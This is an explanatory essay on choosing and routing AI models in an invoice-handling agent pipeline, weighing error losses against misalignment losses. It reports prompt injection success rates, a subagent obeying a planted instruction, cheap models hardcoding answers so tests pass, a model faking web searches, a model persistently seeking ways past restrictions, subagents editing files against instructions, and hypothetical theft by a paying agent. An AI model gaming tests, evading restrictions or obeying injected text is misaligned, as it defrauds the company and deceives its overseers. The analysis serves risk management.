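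For the reading node, the company should first rule out old models and any without good results against prompt injection. Among current models from the same developer, a larger one may still be worth paying for. Opus 5.5's advantage over Haiku 5.5 is large enough to matter at a node that reads email from strangers.

### From one agent to a pipeline

All these tests examine a single agent working on a task. In the invoice pipeline, an attacker's hidden instructions reach the matching node only if the reading node copies them into a company record. The matching node may then be more likely to follow them than if they had arrived in an email.

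A benchmark also gives the share of attacks that succeed, but the company's losses depend on how many people attack it and what each success lets them do. An attack that works 7% of the time could be a serious problem for a node that can pay strangers and a small one for a node that can only sort tickets. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated environments don't reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of a real workplace, where a warehouse system might be down on the day an invoice arrives. The scores also don't show how errors accumulate as one node passes its work to the next.

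Combining agents can also change their capability. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each subagent is rated only C3, but together they can find a gap, work out its cause and start a repair, which makes the whole system C4. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise companies to rate the combined system. A company that puts a weak model at every node could still end up with a pipeline more capable than any of those models alone.

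## Calculating which model to use at a node

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and usually resists more attacks, but it can do more harm if it misbehaves. A short calculation can show which effect is larger at a given node. The formula below is an illustration with invented figures, not a published method.

Two quantities describe the model before anyone checks its work:

- **E** is the expected loss from failures that a more capable model reduces, such as honest errors and successful prompt injections.
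- **M** is the expected loss from failures that a more capable model makes worse, such as finding a way around a payment limit.

Two catch rates describe the supervision. People stop a share e of the losses in E and a share m of the losses in M, which leaves

remaining loss = (1 − e)E + (1 − m)M

Whether a failure belongs in E or M depends on how its frequency changes with capability, not on the model's motive. If weaker models take a forbidden shortcut more often than stronger ones, the shortcut belongs in E, even though it is a misaligned action.

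The closest precedent is *Risk Decomposition*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework. In it, Gooen divides expected losses into accidents and "defection", which is harm by a system pursuing something other than its user's interests. As capability rises, accidents generally fall, but defection may increase. In Gooen's invented example, a component that deploys code has $1,030 of accident risk and $70 of defection risk, while a coordinator has $116 and $404. Gooen would therefore improve the deployer's capability where possible and restrict the coordinator's. In the framework's *Delegation Risk*, a verifier with a 99% catch rate for malicious code reduces an expected loss from $100 to $1.

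### When removing supervision changes the answer

The stronger model is safer if its remaining loss is lower:

(1 − e)E strong + (1 − m)M strong < (1 − e)E weak + (1 − m)M weak

Collecting the E terms on one side and the M terms on the other gives the rule:

(E weak − E strong) / (M strong − M weak) > (1 − m) / (1 − e)

The left side is how many dollars the stronger model cuts from E for each dollar it adds to M. The right side is the ratio of the share of M that gets past reviewers to the share of E that does. The rule applies when the stronger model has the higher M and reviewers miss some errors. If the stronger model has both lower M and lower E, it is safer with or without supervision.

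When reviewers catch both kinds of failure equally well, the right side equals 1, whether they catch 90% of each or none. Removing the supervision then raises both models' losses but doesn't change which model is safer. Supervision therefore affects the choice only if reviewers catch one kind of failure better than the other.

Two hypothetical reviewers illustrate both possibilities. A clerk checks the figures on each document and catches most errors, but only half of the losses in M. A manager phones the supplier before money goes to a new bank account, which stops most attempts to divert money but catches few misread amounts. Losses are in thousands of dollars a month.

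| Reviewer | Model | E | M | Loss with the reviewer | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk** (e = 0.9, m = 0.5) | Weak | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| **Clerk** (e = 0.9, m = 0.5) | Strong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| **Manager** (e = 0.2, m = 0.9) | Weak | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| **Manager** (e = 0.2, m = 0.9) | Strong | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

The weak model is safer while the clerk is there to correct most of its many errors. Without the clerk, those errors go through, so the strong model is safer. The manager has the opposite effect. The strong model is safer while someone makes the phone calls, and the weak model is safer once the calls stop.

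The clerk's situation is probably more common. People usually spot a wrong figure more easily than a convincing false explanation, so removing human checks tends to reduce protection against errors more than protection against misalignment. But a company whose main human check is a call to the bank or the supplier could easily be in the manager's situation.

The clerk might also check only some of the documents, in which case both catch rates fall in proportion. The two models are equally safe when the clerk checks about 83% of the documents, and the strong model is safer below that. A modest cut in the clerk's hours could therefore change which model to use.

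The rule assumes that reviewers catch the same share of failures whichever model the company uses, and they may not. Suppose a different reviewer at the clerk's node catches 70% of both kinds of failure, leaving losses of 0.63 for the weak model and 0.36 for the strong one. If the reviewer trusts the strong model more and catches only 45% of its failures, the strong model's loss rises to 0.66 and the weak model is slightly safer. Removing this reviewer would then make the strong model the safer choice, even though the catch rates for E and M were equal.

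### Adding the running cost

A stronger model is worth its price if it reduces the remaining loss by more than it adds to the running cost. Without the clerk, the strong model in the table saves $900 a month, so at 800 invoices a month the company could pay up to about $1.12 more per invoice for it.

The clerk costs money too. The weak model with the clerk leaves a loss of $250, and the strong model alone leaves $1,200. Keeping the clerk and the weak model is cheaper if the checking costs less than $950 a month plus the extra cost of running the strong model.

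If several nodes share one budget, the company also has to decide where extra spending helps most. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) has a language model estimate how much each phase of a pipeline would gain from more money. An algorithm then divides the budget so that, as far as possible, the last dollar brings the same gain in every phase. On 150 coding tasks, this method kept 94.4% of the quality at half the usual spending, compared with 88.1% when a language model divided the money by itself. The best division was nearly even in a question-answering pipeline, but in the coding pipeline most of the money had to go to a phase that refines the answer. For unwatched nodes, the company would do better to measure remaining loss than average quality, because a small drop in quality can be expensive at a node that pays people.

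### The reading node and the paying node

Nobody checks the invoices that the reading node accepts, so e and m are both zero there, and the stronger model is safer if it reduces E by more than it increases M. Suppose a weak model misreads 1% of the 800 invoices, a strong one misreads 0.25%, and each misread costs $60 on average. Misreads then cost $480 a month with the weak model and $120 with the strong one. Suppose also that five emails a month contain hidden instructions, and that each successful injection costs $9,000. If the success rates per attempt are 0.5% and 0.07%, roughly those estimated for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, injections add $225 a month with the weak model and $32 with the strong one.

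E is then $705 for the weak model and $152 for the strong one. M is a guess, say $10 and $60, since the node can only create invoice records. The stronger model saves $553 in E and adds $50 in M, so the company should prefer it. The company doesn't need a precise figure for M, because the answer would change only if the stronger model added more than $553 a month in M, about 11 times the guessed $50.

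Loose permissions would make the weak model even less attractive at this node. If the reading node could still forward the company's email, a successful injection might cost $50,000 instead of $9,000. That would add about $1,025 a month to the weak model's E and $144 to the strong model's.

At the paying node, tighter permissions help the strong model more than the weak one. Paying a matched invoice is easy, so the two models differ little in E, at perhaps $120 and $60 a month. Suppose the strong model has a 0.05% chance each month of sending away all the money it can reach, and the weak model has a 0.005% chance. The table covers payments made without a manager's approval.

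| What a misaligned model could take | E, weak and strong | M, weak and strong | Total, weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The full balance of $400,000** | $120 and $60 | $20 and $200 | $140 and $260 |
| **$60,000, under a daily limit** | $120 and $60 | $3 and $30 | $123 and $90 |
| **$60,000, or $500 a day for a year** | $120 and $60 | $9 and $93 | $129 and $153 |

The daily limit cuts M by 85%, assuming someone notices the theft within a day. It doesn't change E, because ordinary wrong payments are far below the limit. The reduction in M is enough to make the stronger model safer. But the limit wouldn't stop a model that overpaid a supplier by $500 a day, or $125,000 a year. If each model is as likely to do this as to take everything at once, the weaker model is safer again.

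Ordinary code would be better than either model. It has no aims of its own, so its M is zero, and it would have the lowest total in every row even if it made $60 of wrong payments a month.

### Why M is so hard to estimate

Gooen warns in the framework's *Introduction* that such a calculation is "only as good as your estimates". E is fairly easy to estimate because errors are common enough to count, but the failures in M may be so rare that a company never sees one before it has to choose a model.

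Suppose the paying node handles 800 invoices a month for a year without stealing anything. When an event hasn't happened in n tries, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 9,600 invoices, that is one theft in 3,200, or one every four months. At $60,000 each, the expected loss would be $15,000 a month. The difference in E between the two models was $60, so a year without theft is far too little evidence to choose between them.

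A developer has far more data but has the same problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a minor deception, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. If the company's $30 estimate for M at the paying node were too low by the same factor, M would be $630, and the stronger model would no longer be safer.

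Rarer failures may not appear at all. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing even one is about 10%.

Breaking a rare event into more common steps sometimes makes it possible to estimate the event's probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar ones and repeats. Suppose each round keeps the most extreme 10%, and after three rounds 20% of the responses pass the danger threshold. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations of a model.

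But Eshra and colleagues tested the method on responses that were too long or repetitive, and both problems come in degrees. A model that plans to steal only under particular conditions might show no milder signs that the method could use. The probabilities also apply to artificially generated prompts, not to the emails a company receives.

Developers' own risk assessments don't supply the missing number. Anthropic states the main conclusions of its August 2026 risk report in words, for example that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", which a company can't use in a formula. The report also lists reasons the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for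 measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

It isn't certain that M always grows with capability, either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions to separate consistent errors from random ones:

error = bias² + variance

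A matching node has high bias if it chooses the same wrong order every time, and high variance if it chooses a different order each time. In one family of open models, the larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a company might be overestimating M for strong models. But the experiments mostly used exam questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, which give a model little opportunity to steal. A single accident at a node with wide permissions can also be very expensive.

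OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. A new model that could work alone for long periods kept looking for ways past restrictions where earlier models had given up. Tests before deployment had not revealed this. OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The extra persistence also helped the model with difficult problems, so it could both lower E and raise M.

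### Averaging over M or capping the worst case

If M is uncertain, the company can average over its possible values. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that a strong model's M is $100 a month and a 10% chance that it is $7,100, the average is $800. This is reasonable if the company could survive the bad case. But a 0.05% chance of losing the full $400,000 averages only $200 a month, and that loss could close the company. It makes more sense to rule out such losses first, for instance with a daily limit, and then compare averages among the remaining options.

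*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this choice for a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI adviser wants to help or harm. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI can lie, but its claims have to fit what the doctor already knows, for example that 25% of patients need treatment.

The doctor controls how much information the AI gets. If the information singles out only 1% of patients, a helpful AI can add at most 0.01 per patient and a harmful one can subtract at most 0.01. If it singles out 10%, both limits rise to 0.10. A doctor who goes by the weighted average of the two outcomes will therefore give the AI full information if the helpful case has more than half the weight and none if it has less. A doctor who sets a maximum acceptable loss can choose an amount of information in between.

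The invoice company could do something similar at the matching node. If a fixed rule handled the exact matches, even a model trying to do as much harm as possible could mismatch at most the remaining quarter of the invoices.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026, IASEAI conference) weigh an agent's alignment against its accuracy and "reach", meaning the options it has and the situations it can get into. They prove that handing over every possible decision requires an agent with almost perfectly aligned values. But for a particular kind of decision, a badly aligned agent can be good enough if it is well informed.

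In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, all equally likely. She would lose $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but he weighs each gain or loss by the square root of its size, so a $400 loss matters to him only twice as much as a $100 gain. If he can rule out the loss, he opens the box and Alice gains $117 on average. If he rules out the $25, he opens it even though she then loses $25 on average. Otherwise he leaves it shut, though he is indifferent if he has ruled out the $100.

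Letting Bob decide earns Alice about $23 on average, even though he sometimes acts against her interests. Herrmann and colleagues also have her pay him $50 and still conclude that she should delegate, but in money terms the fee would exceed what his choices earn her.

In the loss formula, greater accuracy mostly lowers E, while poor alignment combined with greater reach raises M. The theory supports choosing a model for each node separately, since a model that is safe enough to read invoices may not be safe enough to pay them. The theory assumes that the agent consistently maximises something, which real models may not do.

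### Moving human review instead of changing the model

A company that can't estimate M may prefer to keep its current model and move its reviewers. A check is worth roughly the chance that the item is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, times the loss the error would cause. Suppose 2% of the correcting node's drafts are wrong, each wrong draft would cost $200, and the clerk catches 70% of errors. Checking a draft then saves $2.80 on average. If a weak model at the matching node gets 5% of its decisions wrong and each error costs $500 after refunds, checking a decision before payment saves $17.50. If the checks take equally long, an hour of the clerk's time could be worth about six times as much at the matching node. With a strong model that gets 1% wrong, a check there saves only $3.50, so there is little reason to move the clerk.

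Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how much review a node needs. If a model gets a share q of its work right and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the share they have to review is at least

(target − q) / ((1 − q)c)

Suppose the company wants 98% of matches to be right. The weak model gets 95% right, so the clerk would have to check 86% of its decisions, or 171 of the 200 each month. At three minutes a check, that takes about eight and a half hours. The strong model gets 99% right and meets the target without checks. The company can compare the cost of those hours with the price of the strong model, though this comparison covers only errors and leaves out M.

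Azevedo also works out how often people should review each node as conditions change. The best quality a pipeline can reach, minus the quality it needs and a penalty for complexity, gives a safety margin. Dividing the margin by the speed at which quality is falling gives the time T that a node can run alone, so people have to review it at least 1/T times per period. A linear program then finds the cheapest schedule:

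minimise the sum of f × cost over all nodes, with f ≥ 1/T at each node

Here f is how often people review the node. Each node has its own minimum f and nothing else limits the schedule, so reviewing every node at its minimum takes the fewest hours. If the clerks don't have enough hours for that, the company has to improve a model, simplify the work or accept lower quality.

Azevedo applies this to a partly reconstructed software project with 2,400 pieces of work. The pipeline could reach a quality of about 0.86 and needed 0.75. Subtracting the complexity penalty of 0.046 left a margin of 0.064. Quality fell by 0.012 per period, so the pipeline could run for about 5.3 periods before someone had to step in.

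The most useful idea in Azevedo's paper is "masking", where corrections later in a pipeline hide poor work earlier on. In the software project, the reviewing agent was right 62% of the time by itself, but its output was 90% right after correction. Anyone who looked only at the corrected work would have greatly overestimated the agent's competence. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

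Masking is especially dangerous for a company that is deciding whether to stop checking a node. If a clerk fixes most of a weak model's mistakes, the final records look good and the model seems reliable enough to run unchecked. The company should measure E from the model's uncorrected output. Azevedo also recommends correcting problems early in the pipeline, since a correction at the reading node keeps the error out of every later node.

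Apart from the reconstructed project, the evidence comes from simulations that use the same assumptions as the theory. Even in those simulations, Azevedo's formula for T overestimated how long a pipeline could run alone by about 20%. The simulated agents also never adapted to their reviewers, so we can learn little from the results about a model that behaves well only when someone is checking.

Within a node, reviewers must still choose which items to check. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by how easily someone could fix it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of checking. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers, but only about 43 had a clear correction in the evidence, compared with 102 under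 the fuller ranking. Fixed rules decided what counted as correctable, and no human reviewers took part.

However, in one run the fuller ranking left every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence unreviewed, because such answers are hard to fix. Weighted by severity, more of the error remained than under the simpler ranking. A clerk who followed the fuller ranking might correct many misread amounts but never reach a plausible false explanation for a large payment. If the company is worried about M, it should set aside some checks for high-value items that are hard to judge, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

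## Routing work to cheaper models, and what it does to risk

The calculations so far assign one model to each node. Many companies now use routing, which means choosing a model for each request or letting one model hand parts of a job to another. They do this mainly to save money, but it also determines how capable the model is at steps nobody watches.

### One disputed invoice, four methods

In one example, a contract allows a 4% surcharge only for delays the invoice company caused. The supplier sends an invoice for $5,200 against an order for $5,000, but an old email shows that the supplier caused the delay. The investigating node has to decide whether the higher price is correct.

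With a **fixed model per node**, the company assigns every investigation to a strong model in advance. The model opens the contract, searches the emails and writes its finding. The company pays the same high price even when the mismatch is only a typing error, but it always knows which model did the work.

A **difficulty router** is a small program that predicts how well each available model would do and what each would cost, then picks one. It runs before anyone investigates the mismatch. Its only information here is a 4% price difference, so it may send the case to a cheap model. That model finds the 4% surcharge in the contract and accepts the invoice. The router has finished by then and doesn't run again.

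In a **cascade**, the cheap model always answers first, and a check decides whether to accept its answer. Suppose the model cites a 4% figure from a contract but gets the answer wrong because it ignores who caused a delay. A check that only confirms that the contract mentions 4% would accept the answer, while one that requires evidence of who caused the delay would reject it and send the case to the strong model.

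A strong orchestrator examines the mismatch itself and works out what information it needs. It sends one cheap subagent to the contract and another to the old emails. The first returns the wording of the clause, the second returns the relevant email, and the orchestrator rejects the surcharge. But if the second subagent misses the email, the orchestrator can reason correctly from the two reports and still get the answer wrong.

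### Predicting difficulty

Commercial routers are poor at recognising difficult requests. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions, ranging from mathematics to office work. It compared each router with a random choice between a cheap model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and a strong one (Claude Opus 5), weighted to match the router's average cost. No router beat the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20.

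Routers can leave the hardest questions with a cheap model partly because developers score routers on accuracy for a given cost. Suppose a cheap and a strong model answer 90% and 98% of easy questions correctly, 50% and 80% of moderately hard ones, and 5% and 10% of the hardest. The strong model adds 30 points on the moderate questions but only 5 on the hardest, so a router tuned to maximize that score sends the hardest questions to the cheap model. This makes sense in a test where a wrong answer and declining to answer both score zero. But when an agent pays invoices, sending a case to a clerk is far better than making a wrong payment.

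Wang and colleagues work at Fastino Labs, an AI company, but their own router did no better than chance either. They conclude that a router adds little when the two models are well chosen. A smaller study, *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), had a similar result. Its learned rule for when to call the stronger model got 87 of 144 questions right, while calling that model at random for the same money would have got about 86.

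### Starting cheap and escalating

A cascade doesn't have to predict difficulty, because it can look at an actual answer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives its average cost for two models as

cost of cheap model + (1 − a) × cost of strong model

where a is the share of cheap answers that the check accepts. If the models cost 1 cent and 10 cents and the check accepts 60% of answers, the average is 5 cents. The cascade saves money whenever a is greater than the cheap model's cost divided by the strong model's, here 10%.

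The formula leaves out the cost of the check, which can exceed the saving. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), one measure of the small model's uncertainty cost as much to compute as ten of that model's answers. On school mathematics problems, a cascade that used this measure cost 1.39 times as much as sending everything to the large model.

The formula also doesn't measure quality, which depends on the check. If each model is right half the time, including when the other is wrong, a perfect check raises accuracy to 75%, while one that accepts every answer leaves it at 50%.

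Escalation works less well for agents, because the cheap model has usually changed something before the strong one takes over. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared handoffs in both directions on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The cheap model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 29.2% of the tasks alone. The table shows the share solved and the cost per task when Qwen worked with a stronger model. Qwen is counted as free because it can run on a company's own computer.

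| Strong model | Strong model alone | Qwen does the first 30%, then the strong model | Strong model starts, then Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 68.1%, $5.32 | 70.8%, $5.00 | 67.3%, $2.77 (handover at 60%) |
| **Kimi K3** | 73.5%, $4.73 | 62.0%, $4.45 | 72.6%, $1.82 (handover at 45%) |
| **GLM-5.3** | 61.1%, $3.16 | 62.8%, $2.93 | 61.1%, $0.56 (handover at 30%) |

Starting with the cheaper model saved 6% or 7% and lowered Kimi's accuracy by more than 11 points, while starting with the stronger model saved between 48% and 82% with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers found the favourable handover points in the last column by trying several. They then trained a small detector to choose when to hand over during the work. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it cut costs by 65.9% on average, but in 10 of the 22 combinations accuracy fell by 5% or more of its original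 value.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that when a strong model took over from a cheap one with the full history, it recovered less than half of the quality gap between the two. With Claude models, this cost more than twice as much as using the strong model from the start. A condensed history raised the recovered share from 47% to 60% and brought the cost close to that of the strong model alone. One explanation is that the full history passes the cheap model's false starts on to the strong model.

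Cascades can still save money when most of the work is easy. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) reports savings that came from the small model finishing many tasks by itself, and predicts that they would disappear if most tasks were hard. Monitoring the cheap model as it works also helps. In *LEASH* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, escalating when signs of uncertainty appeared during a task led to more successes than deciding at the start whether to escalate, though it cost more.

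The cheapest order, in which a strong model does most of the work and a cheap one finishes it, suits programming better than it suits the invoice company. A strong model can write most of the code and a cheap one can fix the small faults, because tests will show whether the fixes worked. In the invoice pipeline, this order would give the cheap model the payment, which is the last step and the hardest to undo.

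### Cheap subagents under a strong model

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tested the orchestrator method by placing software between Claude Code and the models. GPT-6.1 Sol led every task, and the software sent all subagent work to a small model running on a local graphics card. Sol wrote a short brief for each piece of work. The subagent searched the code, ran tests or looked for documents, and returned a report. Sol saw the report but none of the tool output behind it, and wrote the final code or answer itself.

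| Tasks | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with Qwen3.8-27B subagents | Sol's cost, compared with working alone | Total cost, with Qwen at commercial rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** (50 shorter coding tasks) | 46 | 46 | 44% | 57% |
| **SWE-bench Pro** (75 coding tasks) | 63 | 63 | 37% | 43% |
| **DeepSWE** (50 long coding tasks) | 29 | 29 | 33% | 38% |
| **Search** (694 questions) | 663 | 663 | 41% | Not calculated |

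Sol's cost fell by 67% on the long coding tasks and 59% on search. Fifty coding tasks are too few to rule out a drop of several points in score, but the tie on 694 search questions is stronger evidence that quality held. The method increased the median time for a long task from 25 minutes to 38. It also saves less with a model that does less of its own searching and testing. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Sol, its cost fell by only 31%.

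The subagents could be very weak. MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop, solved none of 30 long tasks alone, while Qwen solved five. Yet with MiniCPM subagents, Sol solved 30 of 50 tasks at about a third of its usual cost. This result depended on a short instruction telling Sol to delegate investigation and testing, make all code changes itself and check any fact that a fix relied on. Without the instruction, it solved only 22. Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the small model, so a company could save a good deal by changing how its strong model delegates before it changes any models.

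### An invoice test with 44 cases

The closest published test to the invoice pipeline comes from a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Teo describes in a World Economic Forum article, *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*. Teo and a co-author tested four configurations of agents that investigate and resolve invoice errors for a company with over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. On the same 44 invoices, the premium configuration resolved 91% without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-tier one resolved all of them.

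The premium configuration got 40 invoices right, the budget one 42 and the mid-tier one 44. Their 95% ranges are 79% to 96%, 85% to 99% and 92% to 100% respectively, so they all overlap. Every configuration had the same invoices, and the premium and mid-tier results differ on only four of them. If those two configurations were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. The test is good evidence that an expensive configuration can fail at a narrow task, but very weak evidence about which configuration is best.

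All the failures came in detecting duplicate invoices, which required the agent to weigh five competing rules. Teo says the premium model hedged on borderline cases that a more constrained model flagged. Hedging lowers the score in a test of how many invoices a system resolves alone, but at a node nobody watches it may be the better behaviour if it sends the invoice to a clerk. The test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and Teo expects that the ability to try again might matter more on ambiguous ones.

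One configuration kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model at the node that reads the documents. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up the extracted text before it could start. A company that priced each node separately would have recorded the cheaper reader as a saving.

### How engineers divide the work

Price is a major reason these methods have spread. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who said Claude Fable 5 was excellent but so expensive that engineers "started to think about what work went where."

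In July, Willison (2026) told Fable to choose a suitable weaker model for each coding task and give the work to a subagent that used it. Claude Code saved the instruction as a note for future sessions and added that Sonnet would do substantial coding and Haiku trivial edits. The main model would keep design and anything else that needed judgement, and would review the results before committing them. Willison reported getting a lot done while the Fable allowance ran down more slowly, but gave no figures.

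Malik Chohra chose the subagents' model himself instead of leaving the choice to Fable. In *Fable 5 Crashed My Subagents. The Fix Was the Cheaper Setup*, he describes redesigning six websites over a weekend. Fable handled the design system, and cheaper Opus 4.8 subagents applied it to the sites. He originally made the change because the parallel subagents kept crashing when Fable was the session's model.

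Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, classifies a step as labour if someone can write the test for a correct result before the step begins, and as judgement otherwise. Under this rule, labour can go to the cheapest model that passes the test, while judgement needs the best model. For example, matching an invoice that quotes an order number is labour, and investigating a surcharge is judgement.

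The rule depends on trustworthy test results, but Mane found that cheap models could cheat. In one task, the test should have failed, but in 10 of 13 configurations of one model family the agent made it pass by writing the expected answer into the code. Mane therefore never lets a model check its own work, and gives the check to whoever wrote the specification. Mane also warns about steps that look routine but require judgement. An instruction to update one setting to match another may require deciding which of the two is right, and a cheap model will confidently pick one.

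### Where cost and safety diverge

Easy requests can be among the most dangerous. Paying a $9,000 invoice takes one simple command, so a router that assigns work by difficulty would give it to the cheapest model. Nobody reviews a payment of that size. Mane's rule has the same problem, because a test for whether a payment went out is easy to write.

Routers rarely have the information they would need to choose models better. According to a survey in *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), they differ mainly in how they predict quality and cost, and they treat each request in isolation. If someone split an $18,000 invoice in two, such a router would handle each half as a small, easy payment. GPT-5's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user explicitly asked for, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card*. None of these factors shows whether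 a person will check the result. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) criticises earlier routers for ignoring security and proposes one that predicts usefulness and security separately. This would help at the reading node, where models differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

The savings can also be tiny compared with the losses. Suppose the weak model first processes the matching node's 200 monthly invoices at 1 cent each, and the strong model costs 10 cents an invoice. The weak model gets 10 wrong. An automated check catches seven of these and also escalates 20 correct matches, so 27 invoices go to the strong model. The monthly bill is $4.70, compared with $20 for using the strong model on every invoice. But three wrong matches are never escalated, and if the strong model gets 1% of its invoices wrong, the total is about 3.3 errors, compared with two if it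 had handled all 200. At $500 an error, the company saves about $15 a month on model use but loses about $635 more to errors.

A cheap first stage is particularly risky when it filters what a better model receives. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on web traffic, using a fast model called Jev to pick out suspicious requests for closer examination. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. A cheaper model could reduce that cost by screening the traffic first and forwarding only the most suspicious 20% to Jev. Jev alone escalated 99% of one type of attack absent from its training examples. With a cheaper model screening first, that fell to 79% or 19%, depending on the screening model, and the remaining attacks went through without any alert.

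Cheap subagents come closest to the principle of least intelligence, since weak models do the unsupervised reading. But Gooen combines that principle with narrow permissions, which routing for cost doesn't require. Delegent's coding subagents worked in the same container as the main model and had Claude Code's default tools, apart from web access. In one example, Sol's brief prohibited edits, but the subagent still had the tools to make them. MiniCPM edited source files in 9 of its 50 tasks, although Sol was supposed to make the code changes. The benchmark measured whether the final code worked, so it would not have recorded a subagent reading a password file.

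The main model's review gives limited protection because the model reads only the subagent's report. In Delegent's search tasks, the software also checked whether each quotation appeared in the document that the subagent cited. This check exposes invented evidence but not evidence the subagent left out. Subagents may also follow instructions hidden in the material they read. When Mane planted a harmless instruction in a project's documentation, the local model followed it 16 times out of 20. A cheap subagent might likewise follow an instruction hidden in an invoice and then write a report that looks normal.

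The company can keep most of the savings by listing, for each node, the models that pass its tests for errors and for resistance to hidden instructions, and letting the router choose the cheapest of those. It could also give a search subagent read-only access.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Some companies route requests by risk, but the risk they consider is a dangerous user. Claude Fable 5 is the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, and small AI systems called classifiers screen what it receives. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 at launch either refused flagged requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or handed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and the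 same rules cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why some biology requests switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic judges that it could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Opus 5 can't help such a person as much. The classifiers can't always tell a weapon-maker from a vaccine researcher, so Anthropic accepted many false alarms and at first blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says an August 2026 update cut the number of switched biology requests by about 85% in its own tests.

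A weaker model suits this problem because the harm comes from good answers. Giving a would-be attacker worse instructions makes everyone else safer, though an honest researcher loses some quality or time. This kind of misuse belongs in M in the loss formula because it grows with the model's capability. The clerks at the matching node are not trying to extract dangerous knowledge. Harm there comes mostly from mistakes, and a weaker model would pay more of the wrong invoices.

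Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the company sets the rules for switching by comparing the models' abilities in each subject, rather than treating the weaker model as safer in general. Fable keeps the great majority of requests. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because it is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but it may pass requests for help with exploits to Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it passes risky biology requests to Opus 5.

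OpenAI has used the same approach in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks.

### Sending sensitive conversations to a stronger model

OpenAI routed in the opposite direction, to more capable models, when the risk was a bad answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), it announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its own tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

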